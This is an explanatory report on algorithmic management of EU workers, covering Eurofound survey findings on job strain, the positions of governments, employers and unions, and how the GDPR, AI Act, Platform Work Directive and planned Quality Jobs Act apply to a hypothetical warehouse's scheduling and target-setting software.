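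EPRS reports that algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers in Eurofound's 2024 survey, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. Eurofound's three shares for employees add up to only 47%, so if 42.3% were the share with at least one of the three practices, hardly anyone could have had two. EPRS probably used a broader measure.

Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts workers who say a program does the task in question to a large extent or to some extent. Counting only those who say "a large extent" would give lower figures.

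Workers may also be unaware of the software. Riso and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by the trade union federation UNI Europa and a German foundation of 1,400 workers, mostly in technology and telecoms. Of those surveyed, 34% did not know whether their workplace was introducing algorithmic management. Employers should know more about their own systems, but they may be less willing to describe them as surveillance.

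### Strain, exhaustion and the question of cause

Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management generally reported more job strain, where the demands of a job exceed the resources for meeting them, such as autonomy and support. The link was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring and weakest for automated task allocation.

Among people whose jobs were already strained, those whose performance was monitored by a program reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement with their work than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict. This extra effect was small. Automated task allocation made no difference to the harm that went with strain. Automated scheduling may have reduced it slightly, possibly because some programs make working hours more predictable, but Eurofound did not test this explanation.

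The AIM-WORK results are similar in some respects. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that workers under algorithmic management generally had less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. Software that directs how people do their tasks and how fast they work had the strongest links with reduced discretion and more intense work. But *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) found that some combinations of digital tools, monitoring and algorithmic management had no significant link with working conditions. Conditions were generally worse where employers used all the forms of monitoring and algorithmic management together, or used the combinations more common in manual work.

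None of this proves that the software causes the strain. A call centre, for example, may exhaust its workers because the calls never stop, and monitor them because calls are easy to count. An employer might also introduce monitoring because a team is already struggling, or exhausted workers might be more likely to notice and report it. Researchers can adjust for differences such as sector and occupation, but not for everything that makes one job harder than another.

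Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani also found that the negative outcomes tended to be stronger for workers exposed to several practices at once. One would expect this if the software were partly responsible, but jobs with many such practices may have been more tightly controlled to begin with. Stronger evidence would come from following the same workers before and after their employer introduces a system, and comparing them with similar workers whose employer does not.

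## What did governments, employers and unions want, and what has EU law done?

Governments, employer organisations and trade unions mostly agreed that workers would need new skills, but disagreed about new rules. Unions wanted limits on surveillance and automated decisions, while employers warned that too much regulation would hold back innovation. EU law now covers parts of the problem through the GDPR, the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence) and the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps. All three leave gaps for ordinary employees who get their shifts and targets from software. The European Commission plans to deal with algorithmic management in a Quality Jobs Act, but had not published a proposal by 1 December 2026.

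### The national debates

Eurofound's 2022 review found that AI raised ethical concerns more often than other digital technologies, and that the debate was most prominent in northern and continental member states. According to Riso's 2024 slides, the debate dates back to the mid-2000s in western and Nordic countries and in Spain. The debate was newer in eastern and other southern countries, where governments and social partners mainly worried about skills and the level of digitalisation.

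These differences may partly reflect how widely each country used the technology. In later figures, Denmark had the highest share of workers under algorithmic management and Greece the lowest. But a country can also have little debate because few workers know what the software does.

Unions were especially vocal, issuing ethical guidelines, running awareness campaigns and in some cases proposing policy changes. National laws tended to lag behind the technology and did not always soften its effects. By the time of the 2023 report, most member states were waiting for the EU to finish the AI Act before regulating AI at work themselves.

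### What the 58 interviews found

For the 2023 report, Riso and colleagues drew on 20 interviews with governments, 18 with employer organisations and 20 with trade unions. The interviewees came from Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. The table shows in how many of these nine countries each group raised a concern.

| Concern | Governments | Employer organisations | Trade unions |
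|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Transparency, accountability and trust | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Data protection and privacy | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Discrimination and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Future skills were the most common concern, ahead of privacy and bias. Riso and colleagues consider skills an ethical issue too, because workers who get no training may lose their jobs when the technology changes. It is easier to agree on the need for training than on who should pay for it. In Sweden, the main employers' confederation wanted the state and the social partners to fund retraining, while the largest union confederation thought employers should bear part of the cost.

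Unions had the widest range of concerns. They raised mental health and new psychosocial risks in eight of the nine countries, while among government and employer interviewees, only Swedish ones did. These counts are rough because each group gave only one to three interviews per country, and they do not measure how strongly anyone felt.

### Three views of regulation

Government representatives saw workplace technology as a way to reorganise work, improve safety and extend what workers can do. Several also stressed the importance of public trust, which some public bodies had damaged. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the Dutch government's use of SyRI, a system that profiled people to detect welfare fraud, violated the right to privacy. In Sweden, a union reported the municipality of Trelleborg to the ombudsperson for a lack of transparency about its automated welfare system.

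Governments had different concerns and approaches. German and Swedish representatives worried about the surveillance of remote workers, while Belgian ones were more concerned with work–life balance. Finnish representatives doubted that one set of ethical guidelines could suit every AI system and preferred to assess each technology separately. Spain had gone furthest in legislation. Since 2021, Spanish employers have had to tell worker representatives the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The requirement applies to all companies that use such algorithms, not only delivery platforms.

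The German employers' confederation, the BDA, argued for innovation on the grounds that leading in technology secures jobs in the long term and lets a country set standards. Employers also pointed to ways technology can help workers, such as by protecting their safety or making work easier for people with disabilities. They accepted that legislation is needed to prevent misuse, but feared that overregulation would block useful tools.

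Employers in Finland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden preferred to deal with the risks through collective bargaining and supervision by sector. The BDA also wanted companies to develop their own rules. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise argued that laws need evidence, which often becomes available only in retrospect. This is a reasonable warning about a technology that changes quickly, but workers bear any harm that occurs while lawmakers wait for evidence.

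Unions agreed about training but did not think it was enough. Belgian, Spanish and Swedish unions warned of a culture in which employers constantly watch workers and judge them against fixed metrics. Unions feared surveillance would harm mental health and discourage people from organising. They wanted employers to involve staff early and use explainable algorithms. They considered ethical guidelines useful, but thought only national policies could put them into effect.

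Much of the disagreement was therefore about who should make the rules. A company agreement can fit a particular machine better than a law can, but it requires someone to negotiate for the workers and an employer willing to agree.

### The 2020 framework agreement

The main European employer organisations and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed a framework agreement on digitalisation in 2020. It covers four areas:

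- digital skills and securing employment
- connecting to and disconnecting from work
- AI and keeping humans in control
- human dignity and surveillance

In 2022 Eurofound recommended that the social partners use this agreement to put ethical principles into practice. This made sense because employers and unions had already accepted the principle that humans should control AI, and could adapt it to particular sectors without waiting for new laws.

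But the agreement is "autonomous", which means the signatories' national members carry it out themselves. It gives individual workers no right they can enforce in court. Riso and colleagues found that national social partners had mainly acted on skills and disconnecting, and had somewhat overlooked AI and surveillance. Negotiators were familiar with skills and working time, but algorithms were new and technical.

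Some negotiators went further. A 2021 agreement for Spanish banks gives employees the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. IBM Germany and its works council banned AI systems that automate decisions about people, and set up an AI ethics council. In 2023, Spain's main unions and employers formally implemented the European agreement in a national one, with a chapter on algorithms and AI. Riso and colleagues nevertheless considered comprehensive agreements on the ethics of technology to be exceptions.

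### From trustworthy AI to law

The AI Act turns several voluntary requirements from the expert group's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI into legal duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which the law permits under strict conditions. These requirements include human oversight, transparency and good-quality data. The GDPR is older than the guidelines and already contained some of the same principles.

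Suppose a warehouse company uses software to draw up shifts and set each worker's hourly target for packing boxes. Each of the EU's laws deals with a different part of this system.

#### The GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company must have a legal basis for collecting workers' data, tell workers what the data is for, and collect no more than it needs. Workers can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. Under Article 88, member states can add more specific rules for employment by law or collective agreement.

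Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 would clearly be relevant if the warehouse software dismissed a worker for missing targets. It is less clear whether assigning someone one unpopular shift would have a significant enough effect.

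Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply when a manager genuinely reviews the software's advice. It may still apply if the manager merely approves whatever the software recommends. In SCHUFA, a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

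Hamburg's data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million for breaking the GDPR by monitoring hundreds of employees at a service centre in Nuremberg. But constant monitoring is not always illegal. In 2023 a court in Hanover allowed an Amazon logistics centre to keep measuring employees' working speed through hand-held scanners, because it considered this necessary for the employment relationship.

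Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. Eurofound similarly argued in 2022 that ethics goes beyond compliance.

#### The AI Act

The Act's high-risk category includes AI used to select job applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, and monitor or evaluate workers' performance. It also covers AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. The warehouse software would probably be high-risk if it used AI to rate each packer, but a program that planned shifts only from a sales forecast might not be.

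Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of the data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system, and must tell workers and their representatives before using it. In 2023 two committees of the European Parliament wanted employers to consult representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement". The final law generally requires employers only to inform them.

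The Act does not cover simple software that follows rules written entirely by people, even if it has the same effect on workers as AI. A fixed formula that raises everyone's target by 5% a month could make work more intense without using any AI. The Act also does not set a maximum number of boxes per hour.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the start date is now reported as December 2027. Since February 2025, EU law has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

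#### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. It applies to automated monitoring and decision systems whether or not they use AI. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

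The directive also requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on the workers they employ, so the directive deals with the pace of work more directly than the GDPR or the AI Act does. But the warehouse's employees would get these rights only if they worked through a platform.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Commission urged them that day to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively". If a government is late, workers may struggle to use their new rights against a private company.

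| Law | What it does about the warehouse software | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Limits the use of workers' data and some fully automated decisions | Unreasonable targets and unfair shifts that comply with data protection rules |
| AI Act | Will require oversight and notice if the system is high-risk | Simple rule-based software, and the level of the targets |
| Platform Work Directive | Would require human review and prohibit undue pressure if the workers were platform employees | Conventional employees |

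Other laws fill some of the gaps. EU rules on working time and health and safety still apply to the warehouse, so the company must assess risks to its workers. In Germany, the works council would have a say over technology that monitors performance, and could consult outside experts on AI. A Dutch works council could delay the employer's plans for at least a month and appeal to a court. These rights are most useful where workers have active representatives.

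### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The Quality Jobs Act could extend some of platform workers' protections to ordinary employees. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it in 2025, and the Commission has since consulted unions and employers twice. The aims include making automated decisions more transparent and protecting employees from excessive monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The other priorities are health and safety, subcontracting, fair digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

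The European Parliament also asked for a proposal on algorithmic management in its December 2025 resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, the Commission said it would respond with a legislative act, pending its consultation of the social partners.

Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal for the Act in early December 2026, with a chapter on algorithmic management. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied in Brussels ahead of its publication, according to the construction unions' federation EFBWW. Publishing the proposal will not create new rights, because the Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree on the law. Angene (2026) noted in August, in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, that it was still unclear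 whether the Commission would propose new measures in every area.

Unions want binding rules. ETUC (2026) called for EU legislation on algorithmic management and AI at work in its reply to the first consultation. It had asked in *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action* for a directive based on the principle of "human in control". Employers accepted that principle in the 2020 agreement, so the dispute is mainly about making it enforceable. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who heads a Brussels office for two Finnish union confederations, fears the political climate will weaken the EU's reforms.

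Employer organisations outnumbered unions by 22 to 12 in the first consultation. In interviews with Eurofound, employer organisations had warned about overregulation and preferred collective bargaining. Those would also be arguments against a detailed EU law, but the interviews took place several years before the Commission planned the Act. Employers might find one common set of rules easier to follow than 27 national ones. The German employer organisations that Eurofound interviewed already wanted more uniform laws across Germany's federal states, to reduce complexity and legal uncertainty.

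Aloisi and De Stefano, who support the Act, want it to cover every sector and technology. They propose risk assessments before and during a system's use, bans on intrusive surveillance, independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. Under their proposals, employers would also remain responsible for software they buy. This would partly settle who is accountable when software makes a mistake, a question Eurofound's experts left open. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for harm caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

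Aloisi and De Stefano also want unions to be able to bargain over a system's design, because workers who hear about it shortly before installation have little influence. They cite an experiment by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in three German firms. Consulting workers preserved the technology's productivity gains and improved job quality, which suggests that consultation need not make innovation less productive. But the experiment covered only three firms, and Germany's tradition of works councils may make consultation easier there than elsewhere. It also tested only consultation, so it does not show that full bargaining rights would work equally well.

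### Eurofound's recommendations and the new laws

Several EU measures resemble what Eurofound recommended, although some apply only to particular workers or systems.

| Recommendation | Eurofound report | Closest EU measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consider job quality as well as legal compliance | 2022 | Platform Work Directive; planned Quality Jobs Act |
| Reassess technology when an employer finds a new use for it | 2022 and 2023 | GDPR limits on using personal data for new purposes |
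| Give worker representatives access to technical expertise | 2023 | Right to expert help under the Platform Work Directive |
| Use "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2023 | Sandboxes under the AI Act |

The Commission proposed both the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive in 2021, before Eurofound published either report, so the resemblance does not mean that the reports led to these laws. The 2023 report even cites a Spanish sandbox, set up to prepare for the AI Act, as an example to follow.

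Eurofound also relied more on voluntary measures than the EU's legislators did. Riso and colleagues recommended awareness campaigns, ethics education, practical guidance and possibly a chief ethics officer in each organisation. They also mentioned quality labels for ethical technology, but warned that these could become ethics washing.

Riso and colleagues considered company-level agreements among the best tools for dealing with technology that keeps changing. In the warehouse, such an agreement could limit the hourly target and require new negotiations whenever the software changed. But a warehouse with no union or works council would probably have no agreement, and its workers would depend on the law.
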